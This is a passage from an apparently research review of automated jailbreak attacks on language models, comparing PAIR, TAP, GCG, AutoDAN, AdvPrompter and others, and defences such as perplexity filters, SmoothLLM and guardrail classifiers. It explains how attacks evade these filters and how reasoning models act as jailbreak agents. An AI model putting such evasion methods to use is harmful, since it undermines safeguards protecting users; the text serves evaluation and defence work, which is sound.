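| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% / 45.3% | 17.0% / 13.6% | 16.2% / 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% / 39.0% | 31.0% / 24.8% | 25.0% / 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% / 45.1% | 60.0% / 48.0% | 60.8% / 60.8% |

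PAIR loses exactly a fifth of its success rate on every target, the largest possible discount. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 rounds in their experiments, so the discount doesn't show when PAIR first succeeded. GCG loses less than PAIR although it evaluates the target far more often, because the metric counts a whole GCG step as one call and stops counting at the step with the lowest loss. The metric also divides calls by each method's own limit, so 20 calls out of 20 receive the same penalty as 250 out of 250, and an attacker can reduce the penalty by announcing a higher limit.

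Plotting the success rate against the number of calls, as He and colleagues do, avoids these problems. Menon and Cheng's undiscounted figures are more informative than their discounted ones. PAIR's 17% success rate on Vicuna-7B is far below the 88% that the PAIR paper reports for the 13-billion-parameter version, so this was a weak run of the method. Even so, a single persuasive rewrite came within six percentage points of the success rate of 20 rounds of PAIR on all three targets.

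## Experiments that vary attacker and target strength

The comparisons at equal cost mostly used small attacker models. A stronger attacker might find jailbreaks that a small one misses, and a stronger target might recognise prompts that fool a weaker one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both attacker and target, testing more than 500 pairings. Twenty-two open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families served in both roles, and five closed models from OpenAI and Google served only as targets.

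Safety training may have made GPT-3.5 less effective in PAIR's small comparison of attack models. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning all 22 of their attackers to stop refusing. This changed the attackers' scores on a general exam by at most four percentage points, so they stayed about as capable as before. But some became worse at following instructions, and the smallest often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Attempts in the wrong format counted as failures, so the fine-tuning may explain part of the small attackers' poor results.

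### Four attacks with up to 25 attempts

The main analysis uses PAIR and Crescendo, and an appendix adds TAP and PAP. Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden request turn by turn, dropping its last message if the target refuses. With the bookshop assistant, it might ask about the novel's setting first and its ending several questions later. PAP rewrites the request with a persuasion technique each time and ignores the target's earlier replies.

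Each attack had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier checked all the answers afterwards, and an attack counted as successful on a request if at least one attempt succeeded. Every target had the same cautious system prompt, which kept the success rate of plain requests low.

TAP did best overall and PAP did worst, although PAP tended to do better on well-protected targets. Crescendo was generally weaker than PAIR. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's earlier success to its inventors' use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

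### From exam scores to success rates

To measure capability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law on which random guessing scores about 11%. They define the capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

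The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 20% to 30% adds 0.54, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, which reflects how much harder the last few points are to gain. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers,

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the attacker's score, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. Converting the logits back to percentages turns the line into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

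Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scores 41% on the exam, and its line has k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. Against an attacker that scores 62%, such as Qwen2.5-72B, the gap is 0.85. The line gives 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80, which converts to a predicted success rate of 69%. If the attacker is Mistral-7B, which scores 30%, the gap is −0.48 and the predicted success rate is 24%.

Average success across the targets rose almost linearly with the attacker's exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Panfilov and colleagues also found that the highest success rate any attacker reached against each target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and quickly beyond that. When the gap was below −3.5, as it would be for an attacker scoring 15% against a target scoring 86%, success never exceeded 20%.

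The researchers repeated the PAIR experiment with 50 requests from ClearHarm, a set limited to unambiguously dangerous requests. Every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench, which is surprising given the subject matter. Better attackers still succeeded more often than weaker ones, and the curves had the same shape as on HarmBench.

### How much the gap explains

Each line covers a single target, whose own score is the same for every attacker, so subtracting that score from the attacker's only changes b. The lines therefore show that more capable attackers do better, but they can't show that the gap matters. On average, they account for about 60% of the variation in success rates. Testing whether more capable targets resist better requires comparing targets against the same attacker. The fitted lines predict the following success rates for two of the attackers.

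| Target | Target's exam score | Mistral-7B as attacker (30%) | Qwen2.5-72B as attacker (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 80% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 50% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 24% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59% | 38% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 3% | 12% |

The Qwen2.5 models behave as the theory predicts. The weak attacker does worse as the target becomes more capable, and the strong attacker is barely affected. The Llama-3 models don't follow this pattern. The 70-billion-parameter version is about as easy to jailbreak as the 1-billion-parameter version, even for an attacker that it far outscores.

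Differences between model families are even larger. When attacker and target have equal MMLU-Pro scores, the lines predict 2% success against Llama-2-7B and 95% against Qwen2.5-32B. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and problem-solving, and a developer can give a model a lot or a little safety training whatever its score. Knowing the capability gap is therefore not much use without knowing how thoroughly the developer trained the target to refuse.

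The three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B are the largest exceptions, since all four resisted much stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues leave them out of the overall trend for targets, which makes the trend look more consistent. They interpret these results as evidence that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer, and this seems right.

Differences in safety training could also explain the sharp fall in success against the most capable targets. Apart from Qwen2.5-72B, every target that outscored the best attacker was a closed model from OpenAI or Google, and those companies may train their models for safety differently from the open models' developers. The exam scores also aren't fully comparable. Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from a benchmarking site and the developers' own documents.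 If those scores allowed for reasoning, which usually helps on this exam, the score gaps between open and closed models are overstated.

The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for the closed models, which were not used in the fit. This is a fair test of the curve's shape but a weaker test of prediction, because the Llama-3 curve lay in a different position and nobody could have known beforehand which family the closed models would resemble.

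### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also use a median line to forecast how well people will do against future models. They assume a human tester would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and conclude that manual red teaming will become less effective as models become more capable than people.

The published line has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept b of −0.7, but the paper is inconsistent about the intercept's sign. Its equation for single targets adds b, which would mean 33% success when attacker and target have equal scores, while a formula on one of its graphs subtracts b, which would mean 67%. The second reading fits the data better, since most of the individual targets have positive intercepts. For a future model that scores 95%, the first reading gives 14% and the second gives 39%.

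The forecast's assumption about people is a bigger problem, because an expert's exam score is a poor measure of skill at getting round a chatbot's refusals. The self-described novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment often succeeded without any special knowledge. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which neither PAIR nor Crescendo can do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If a human tester uses a strong model as an assistant, the person's own score no longer matters much. The forecast is a reasonable warning that today's manual methods may stop working, but it gives no reliable date or rate.

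### Persuasion and social science

Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam and less strongly with their science and engineering scores. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and recommend that developers test models for these abilities before release.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so all the correlations were high, and with only 22 attackers, small differences between the correlations could be due to chance. Multiple-choice questions about psychology also test knowledge of the subject, which isn't the same as being persuasive. A much better test would change a model's persuasiveness without changing its other abilities.

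### The judge inside the loop

In most of these experiments, each attacker also served as its own judge. To separate the two roles, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge. The more capable judges agreed more closely with HarmBench's classifier, but success over 25 attempts hardly changed. A more capable judge raised success only when the researchers counted just the prompt it ranked highest.

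TAP's sharp drop in performance with a poor evaluator doesn't contradict this, because false positives ended its search early. Panfilov and colleagues' version of PAIR always used all its attempts and left the final check to a separate classifier. A developer who can do the same can save money by using a weak judge. An attacker with few target calls still needs a judge accurate enough to stop the search at the right time.

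If the quality of the judge's feedback made no difference, these two attackers probably weren't learning much from it, but both are weak by current standards. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attackers that can try prompts on the target and revise them. On tests of whether a model obeys the right instructions when several conflict, revising prompts this way worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of target calls, and the advantage grew with more calls.

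### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver took a simpler approach in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, then left each to hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. Unlike PAIR's target, these targets had the whole conversation in their context, so an attacker could build up to a request gradually. The test covered 70 requests in seven categories, and three language models scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

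The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew an answer with the top score of 5 at least once. Each request produced 360 answers, from four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, and a single 5 among them counted as a success. The rate was below 97% for every individual attacker and every individual target. Top scores made up 7.89% of answers in cybercrime, the category where they were most common, and 2.31% in the category where they were rarest.

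DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3-235B on 13%. The next table shows, for seven of the targets, the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer.

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71% |
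| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% |

Each target's figure covers 40 answers per request, so it too is a rate over many attempts. The large difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 matches what Riegler and colleagues found when a person read the answers. Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 answers themselves, and their scores were close to the average of the three judges. But the judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, and two of them were also targets. The researchers couldn't check whether most of the harmful answers were correct.

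In a control experiment, the researchers sent each request directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant target, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of requests. This shows that the conversations contributed to the attackers' success, but the comparison is uneven because a plain request had one chance per target and the attackers had 40 chances.

Another control replaced the reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning at length, and gave it the same instructions. Only four of the 900 answers it elicited scored a 5. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, so this is good evidence that reasoning training helped. But the control covered only one model and a random subset of the requests. DeepSeek-V3 also had a higher average score (0.89) than Qwen3-235B (0.55), which does reason, so reasoning training alone doesn't make a model a good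 attacker.

The attackers were also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests, because people had already done some of the work, as with PAIR. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't work, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote longer instructions that suggested persuasion strategies and refined them in extensive pretests. The attackers mostly used the suggested strategies and added little of their own. Flattery and attempts to build rapport appeared in 85% of their messages.

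### Attackers that refuse

A capable model is no use as an attacker if it won't attempt jailbreaks. *ATTCK-R* reports that most of the instruction-tuned models its researchers tried refused the role. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes declined outright and sometimes kept to the required format through a long conversation without attempting a jailbreak. The researchers ended up using only Qwen-3 models.

The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study also had lapses. Qwen3-235B often announced its strategy to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped on ethical grounds, but usually after obtaining a harmful answer. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and had the highest average harm score of the four.

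This complicates Panfilov and colleagues' finding that stronger models are better attackers, because they first removed the attacking models' refusals. Their ranking applies to open models altered in this way. For a closed model used as supplied, how often it refuses to attack can matter more than how capable it is.

### Do more capable targets resist better?

Both studies found that attackers vary widely in strength and that a new model can endanger systems already in use. Their results on targets are harder to reconcile. Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, resisted the reasoning models better than the newer and generally more capable DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. If resistance depended on capability alone, we would expect the opposite, so safety training again looks like the more important factor. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini are both capable and resistant, which fits either explanation.

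Some attacks even need a capable target. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that when a request is encoded or otherwise transformed, a weak model doesn't understand it and gives a harmless answer. A stronger model understands the request, so the attack succeeds unless safety training has covered that form. Reasoning can also add a weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that an attack that hides harmful requests within a model's chain of thought succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests. Panfilov and colleagues tested only attacks that resemble human persuasion, so the trend they found may not extend to either of these kinds.

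A developer's newer models aren't always more resistant. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1.

### Attack skill without general capability

Exam scores are also an incomplete measure of attackers. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their framework could miss a weak model trained specifically to attack, though they note that such attackers have often transferred poorly to newer targets. Training did enable Li and colleagues' one-billion-parameter investigator to jailbreak the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

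*GPT-Red* tested much stronger models, and its attacker, trained by self-play, succeeded more often than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 with the same number of target calls. The attack environment was quite unlike HarmBench, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks.

*AB jailbreaking* attributes a 99% success rate on one set of requests to its use of a larger attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a smaller attacker, the average over four sets was 93%. This is weak evidence that generally more capable models are better attackers, because the requests changed along with the attacker and the targets were all older models with 7 billion parameters.

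## Tests against filters and hardened models

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker faced only the target model. A developer can also screen prompts before they reach the model, screen answers before they reach the user, or train the model further on known attacks. The readable methods were designed with the perplexity filter in mind, because that defence stops GCG.

### How a perplexity filter works

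A perplexity filter uses a language model to calculate the perplexity of each incoming prompt and rejects prompts above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using a sample of text that should pass. Chao and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity among the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with no attack added. Liu and colleagues based theirs on the AdvBench requests. Such a filter lets plain harmful requests through to the target model, which relies on its safety training to refuse them, and blocks only text with higher perplexity. Benchmark requests are short, tidy sentences, so this method gives little idea of how many ordinary messages the filter would block.

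Zhu and colleagues instead used over 20,000 ordinary prompts that people had written to chatbots. They scored the prompts with Vicuna-13B and set the threshold at 884, which 10% of them exceeded. Refusing one message in ten would be impractical for a developer, and Zhu and colleagues suggest sending flagged messages for further checks, such as manual review.

Fluent prompts pass because the filter measures only how predictable the wording is. A request for a scene in which a teacher explains the clues in a detective novel is ordinary English, so it can pass regardless of what the bookshop assistant reveals in reply. The suffixes that Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN generated on Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126. To reduce the attack's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

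That figure also means that fewer than 10% of ordinary prompts were as predictable as most of AutoDAN's suffixes, so a filter that rejected unusually predictable text might have caught many of the suffixes. An attacker could easily evade such a filter, though, by giving readability a little less weight.

### Why the published perplexities can't be compared

Three of the papers measured the perplexity of their own attack and of GCG's, all with Vicuna-7B as the target.

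| Measured by | Scoring model | Text scored | GCG | Own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (genetic AutoDAN) | GPT-2 | Jailbreak prompt | 1,532 | 46 |
| Zhu and colleagues (gradient-guided AutoDAN) | Vicuna-13B | Suffix, given the request | 287,884 | 12 |
| Paulus and colleagues (AdvPrompter) | Llama-2-7B, base version | Suffix, given the request | 91,473 | 12 |

The perplexity figures for GCG differ by a factor of almost 190, although the attack and the target are the same, so the figures of 12 for AdvPrompter and 46 for the genetic AutoDAN don't show that AdvPrompter writes more fluently. Perplexity depends on the scoring model, and it can depend even more on which text is scored. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and the 20-token suffix after it has a perplexity of 90,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(50 × 90,000), or about 2,100, because perplexity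 is calculated from the average log probability of the tokens. Some filters score short stretches of a prompt separately so that a fluent request can't mask a gibberish suffix.

The choice of scoring model can also favour one attack. Paulus and colleagues scored AdvPrompter's suffixes with the same base model whose probabilities they had used for the readability loss in training. Zhu and colleagues' gradient-guided AutoDAN used probabilities from Vicuna-7B, and they scored its suffixes with the larger Vicuna. When Paulus and colleagues ran the same method on Vicuna-7B and scored the suffixes with Llama-2, their average perplexity was 76 instead of 12. Different settings may explain part of the change, but a fair ranking would need a scoring model that none of the attacks had used.

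### Fluency against a resistant target

Comparisons between targets are more reliable when one group made all the measurements. AdvPrompter's suffixes had an average perplexity of 7 on Pythia-12B, 10 on Falcon-7B, 12 and 16 on the two Vicuna models, 42 on Mistral-7B and 87 on Llama-2-7B. Llama-2 was the hardest of the six to jailbreak, and its suffixes were the least fluent even though Paulus and colleagues had given readability 50% more weight for it than for the others. The warm start that made AdvPrompter much more successful on Llama-2 also raised the perplexity there to 159. On Vicuna-7B, it had little effect on either success or perplexity.

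This suggests that fluency is harder to keep against a resistant target, because fewer natural continuations work and the search has to use odder ones. Resistance can't be the only factor, because the suffixes for Mistral-7B were less fluent than those for either Vicuna model, even though Mistral-7B was among the easiest models to jailbreak. The gradient-guided AutoDAN also lost fluency in Paulus and colleagues' tests, where the perplexity of its universal suffixes rose from 76 on Vicuna-7B to 374 on Llama-2.

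The genetic AutoDAN was much less affected. Liu and colleagues measured perplexities of 46 on Vicuna and 54 on Llama-2, although their fitness score doesn't include readability. Their search rearranges or rewords a human-written passage with a perplexity of 23, so the text stays fairly close to the original. The word search makes the text somewhat less fluent, since the perplexities without it were 37 and 40.

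Even a perplexity of 159 is close to the median of 126 that Zhu and colleagues found for ordinary prompts. The comparison is rough because the scoring models differ, but a filter with a threshold near 884 would probably let through most of AdvPrompter's suffixes for Llama-2.

### Success rates behind a perplexity filter

Zhu and colleagues tested their filter on three attacks, using suffixes optimised on 25 requests. One was a version of GCG with a penalty for improbable text. The table gives the success rate without the filter and then with it.

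| Target | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | Gradient-guided AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96.4% / 0% | 86.9% / 21.1% | 88.0% / 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96.0% / 0% | 87.2% / 69.6% | 89.3% / 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 0% | 94.0% / 78.7% | 95.5% / 95.5% |

The filter stopped all ordinary GCG attacks but no AutoDAN attacks. In the middle column, where the attacker knows about the filter, a simple penalty recovered most of GCG's success on Guanaco and Pythia but only about a quarter of it on Vicuna.

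A perplexity filter doesn't always stop GCG. In Liu and colleagues' test, GCG still succeeded 39% of the time on Vicuna and 41% on Guanaco, and its success rate fell to zero only on Llama-2. They scored prompts with GPT-2, which gave GCG's prompts much lower perplexities, so more of them may have stayed under the threshold. The filter didn't change the genetic AutoDAN's success rate.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Microsoft's Azure service included a different kind of filter, one that looks for harmful content. It let through 90% of GCG's unreadable prompts and 79% of AutoDAN's readable ones, so it blocked the readable prompts about twice as often. This is probably because such a filter responds to meaning, and the purpose of a fluent prompt may be clearer than that of a request followed by gibberish.

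### PAIR against two defences

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against a perplexity filter and against SmoothLLM, a defence that four of PAIR's six inventors also designed. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the target answer all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority, so the user gets a refusal if most copies draw one. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters. A few changed characters are usually enough to ruin GCG's suffixes.

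| Target | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, perplexity filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, perplexity filter | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 81% | 39% | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 17% | 10% | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 40% | 25% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

Most of PAIR's prompts passed the perplexity filter, as expected, but its success on GPT-3.5 fell by two thirds. The same filter screened all the prompts, so the ones that had worked on GPT-3.5 may have been less fluent. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 refused some prompts when it received them a second time, since commercial models don't always repeat an answer even with the randomness turned down.

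SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, even though a good language model, like a person, can easily read a sentence with a tenth of its letters changed. The majority vote is part of the explanation. If each altered copy of a prompt has an 80% chance of jailbreaking the model, a majority of ten copies will work 97% of the time, but this falls to 17% if each copy has a 40% chance. SmoothLLM therefore mainly removes prompts that barely worked, and it has to generate ten answers instead of one for every message from every user.

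### Static and adaptive tests

Chao and colleagues ran a static test, in which they used PAIR to find prompts by attacking undefended models and then sent those prompts to the defended ones. A real attacker would run PAIR against the defended system from the start, and if the filter blocked a prompt, the attacker model would write another.

A static test therefore gives the attacker one chance per request, where PAIR normally has up to 90. On GPT-4, 52% of the successful prompts still worked against SmoothLLM. If PAIR had collected three working prompts for each of those requests, and each had an independent 52% chance of working against SmoothLLM, at least one would have worked for 89% of the requests. The overall success rate would then have been 43% instead of 25%, close to the undefended 48%. Real prompts for the same request probably have similar weaknesses, so the true figure would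 be lower than 43%, but the static test still understates the attack's success rate. Nasr and colleagues argue more generally in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

Static tests measure how well a defence stops prompts already in circulation. This is useful because someone who copies a jailbreak from a website usually won't rerun the search that produced it.

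### Training the target on AdvPrompter's prompts

AdvPrompter can write thousands of jailbreaks in an hour or so, so defenders can use it to generate training data quickly. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts each against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, paired each prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned both models on them for a single pass. They then repeated the attack with the same AdvPrompter. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on requests outside AdvPrompter's training set, and the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

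| Target | Success within six attempts | Success in one attempt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before | 81.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, after | 3.8% | 0.9% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 93.3% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 1.9% | 0.0% | 59.1% |

After the fine-tuning, the attack almost stopped working, and the targets lost no measurable knowledge. But this static test greatly overstated how much the fine-tuning helped, because AdvPrompter was still using what it had learned about the old targets. When Paulus and colleagues continued training it against the hardened models, its success rate recovered to about a third of what it was on the original models. For a single attempt, that would be roughly 14% on Vicuna and 20% on Mistral, compared with about 1% and 0% in the static test.

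The experiment also does not show whether the hardened models would resist other attacks. Both rounds used AdvPrompter's short suffixes, and a model that has learned to refuse these may well comply with PAIR's rewritten requests or the genetic AutoDAN's long role-plays. Broader resistance may be possible, since other researchers have trained models against disturbances to their internal representation of a prompt and report more resistance to both GCG and AutoDAN.

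MMLU is a poor test of side effects here, because a model can become far too cautious in conversation and still answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Every example in the fine-tuning data ended in a refusal, which could teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which are matched to its harmful ones, would be a better check. In the conference version of their paper, Paulus and colleagues call this kind of training "a promising strategy", which seems about right.

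Paulus and colleagues suggest repeating the cycle, training AdvPrompter and the target in turn. They ran it only once, so it isn't known whether more rounds would keep weakening the attack or just replace one weakness in the target with another.

### Classifiers that read the prompt or the answer

Fluency alone doesn't get a prompt past a classifier that looks for harmful content instead of strange wording. In October 2026, Tan and colleagues tested two such filters against readable attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, with ten target calls per request. They ran Llama Guard 3 on the prompts and, separately, on the answers. They also tested a new filter on the answers, based on Jev, a model that gives probabilities for fixed options, such as whether an answer refuses or complies.

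| Defence | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 76% | 45% |
| Perplexity filter | 57% | 76% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the prompt | 32% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the answer | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| Jev on the answer | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The perplexity filter stopped none of the attacks. Against PAIR and TAP, Llama Guard did better when it checked the answers than when it checked the prompts, probably because an attacker model can disguise a request but a useful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form.

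The Jev results look better than they should. As Tan and colleagues define the score, Jev compares the answer with the original harmful request, but a deployed filter would have only the attacker's disguised version. A filter on answers also works much like the judge that counts successes. If the two always agreed, the success rate would be zero, even if both missed the same harmful answers. The tests were also static, since the researchers applied the filters only to each attack's final prompt or answer.

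In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared three existing classifiers with their own system. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare a prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and summaries of published attack strategies, then compares the answer with known harmful ones. The table shows the share of attack prompts against Vicuna-7B that each defence detected from either the prompt or the answer (PromptGuard checks only the prompt). The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmless prompts that each defence wrongly flagged.

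| Defence | PAIR | TAP | Genetic AutoDAN | GCG | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 33% | 33% | 100% | 60% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 49% | 39% | 51% | 46% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62% | 56% | 73% | 76% | 0.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 77% | 83% | 100% | 81% | 1.6% |

PAIR and TAP were harder to detect than the genetic AutoDAN in almost every case, although all three write readable text. Chang and colleagues explain that AutoDAN's prompts look different but repeat the same role-play idea, so a system that has stored a few of them can recognise the rest. That idea comes from the human-written seed that gives AutoDAN its head start. When they started GuardrailAgent with an empty store and let it learn only from attacks it had caught by checking the model's answers, it soon detected nearly all of AutoDAN's prompts but remained much weaker on PAIR's and TAP's.

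Some of the undetected prompts may have been harmless, because PAIR in particular drifts off topic. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that had drawn an answer StrongREJECT rated harmful from ChatGLM3-6B, another weakly protected model. Llama Guard 4 caught 65% of these and OpenAI Moderation 46%. Checking the answers with the same classifier added little. Llama Guard 4 missed 41% of the prompts and then caught only 14% of the answers to those. Its mistakes on prompts and answers are evidently correlated, so a developer can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many attacks would pass both checks.

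The false positive rates are low, but they apply to every user. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a classifier that detects 60% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless messages would catch 60 attacks in a million messages and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 2.2%, it would wrongly flag about 22,000, and a perplexity filter with Zhu and colleagues' settings would wrongly flag about 100,000. The true rates may also be higher, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts for this test, and real questions about medicine or computer security can look much more like attacks.

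GuardrailAgent has higher detection rates, but it takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check the answer, and it costs between $0.006 and $0.009 per message. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the developer spends at least $60 on screening for each attack, while PAIR's inventors put the cost of a successful attack at under three cents.

Chang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled the stored jailbreaks. More prompts got past the similarity check, but the check for known strategies caught enough of them that overall detection improved. This was a fairly weak test because the attacker tried to evade only one of the two checks.

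*DARWIN* (2026) reports a harder test, in which TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo attacked two guardrail models directly. Across two sets of requests, TAP got past the guardrails on 42% to 59% of requests, after an average of 42 to 50 queries. AutoDAN-Turbo did so on 61% to 79%, after an average of 25 to 41. On both sets, each attack succeeded more often against the weaker guardrail than against any of the four chat models in the same experiment. Fooling a guardrail is easier than jailbreaking a chat model, though, because the attacker only needs the guardrail to label a prompt as safe, and the chat model behind it may still refuse to answer.

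## Tests on recent models

PAIR, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter were first tested on models from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of which have since been replaced. Researchers have since run some of these attacks on models from 2025 and 2026, and the results vary widely. TAP, for example, succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-5.1 in one study and on half of those to GPT-5 in another. The studies differ in their requests, judges, attacker models and call limits, so a success rate is hard to interpret without those details.

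### HarmBench as a starting point

HarmBench, from February 2024, was the first broad comparison of automated attacks to use the same set of requests and the same judge, a trained classifier, throughout. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods, including GCG, PAIR, TAP and the genetic AutoDAN, against 33 models and defences. Every target was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all of them. A model's size didn't predict how well it resisted the attacks.

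The rates are now mostly of historical interest, because the newest commercial models in the comparison date from late 2023 and it predates AdvPrompter and AutoDAN-Turbo. The requests and the classifier have stayed useful longer. Tan and colleagues still used the classifier as a judge in October 2026.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

A benchmark like HarmBench goes out of date unless people keep adding new attacks, each of which normally takes an engineer days or weeks to implement. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to do this work. One agent reads a paper and plans the program, another writes it, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, 22 of them with the help of the original code.

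Fang and colleagues then ran each attack under the conditions of its original paper, as closely as they could. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, a small difference because higher and lower results cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below their published rate to 20 above. PAIR reached 64% on GPT-4, compared with a published 62%, and TAP reached 86% on GPT-4o, compared with 94%. The published rates come from 50 requests, so TAP's shortfall is four requests and could easily be chance.

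The procedure also pushes the mean deviation upwards. If an attack fell more than ten points short, the agents got another chance to repair it and kept the repair unless it lowered the success rate. They did not correct attacks that overshot. The repairs raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points. Without them, the mean deviation would have been about −1.5 points, which is still a close match.

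Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, report a similar pattern for six attacks. The attacks' mean success rate was 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the original papers, but individual attacks differed from their published rates by between −34 and +37.5 points. A benchmark can therefore be accurate on average and still give a very inaccurate result for one method. One cause is that papers leave out details. In a test on five attacks, Fang and colleagues' agents averaged 86.3% with the inventors' code and 66.5% with only the paper.

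After rebuilding the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues ran them all on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. They kept each attack's default settings, so they didn't equalise the number of calls. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on the open model Qwen3-14B, but 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b.

Of the methods that write readable prompts with an attacker model, the 30 attacks include PAIR and TAP but not AdvPrompter or any of the three AutoDANs. On GPT-5.1, TAP succeeded on 0% of requests, while one attack from 2025 succeeded on 94%. The six attacks that refine their prompts using the target's replies, including PAIR and TAP, averaged 26.8%, so the five other than TAP must have averaged about 32%.

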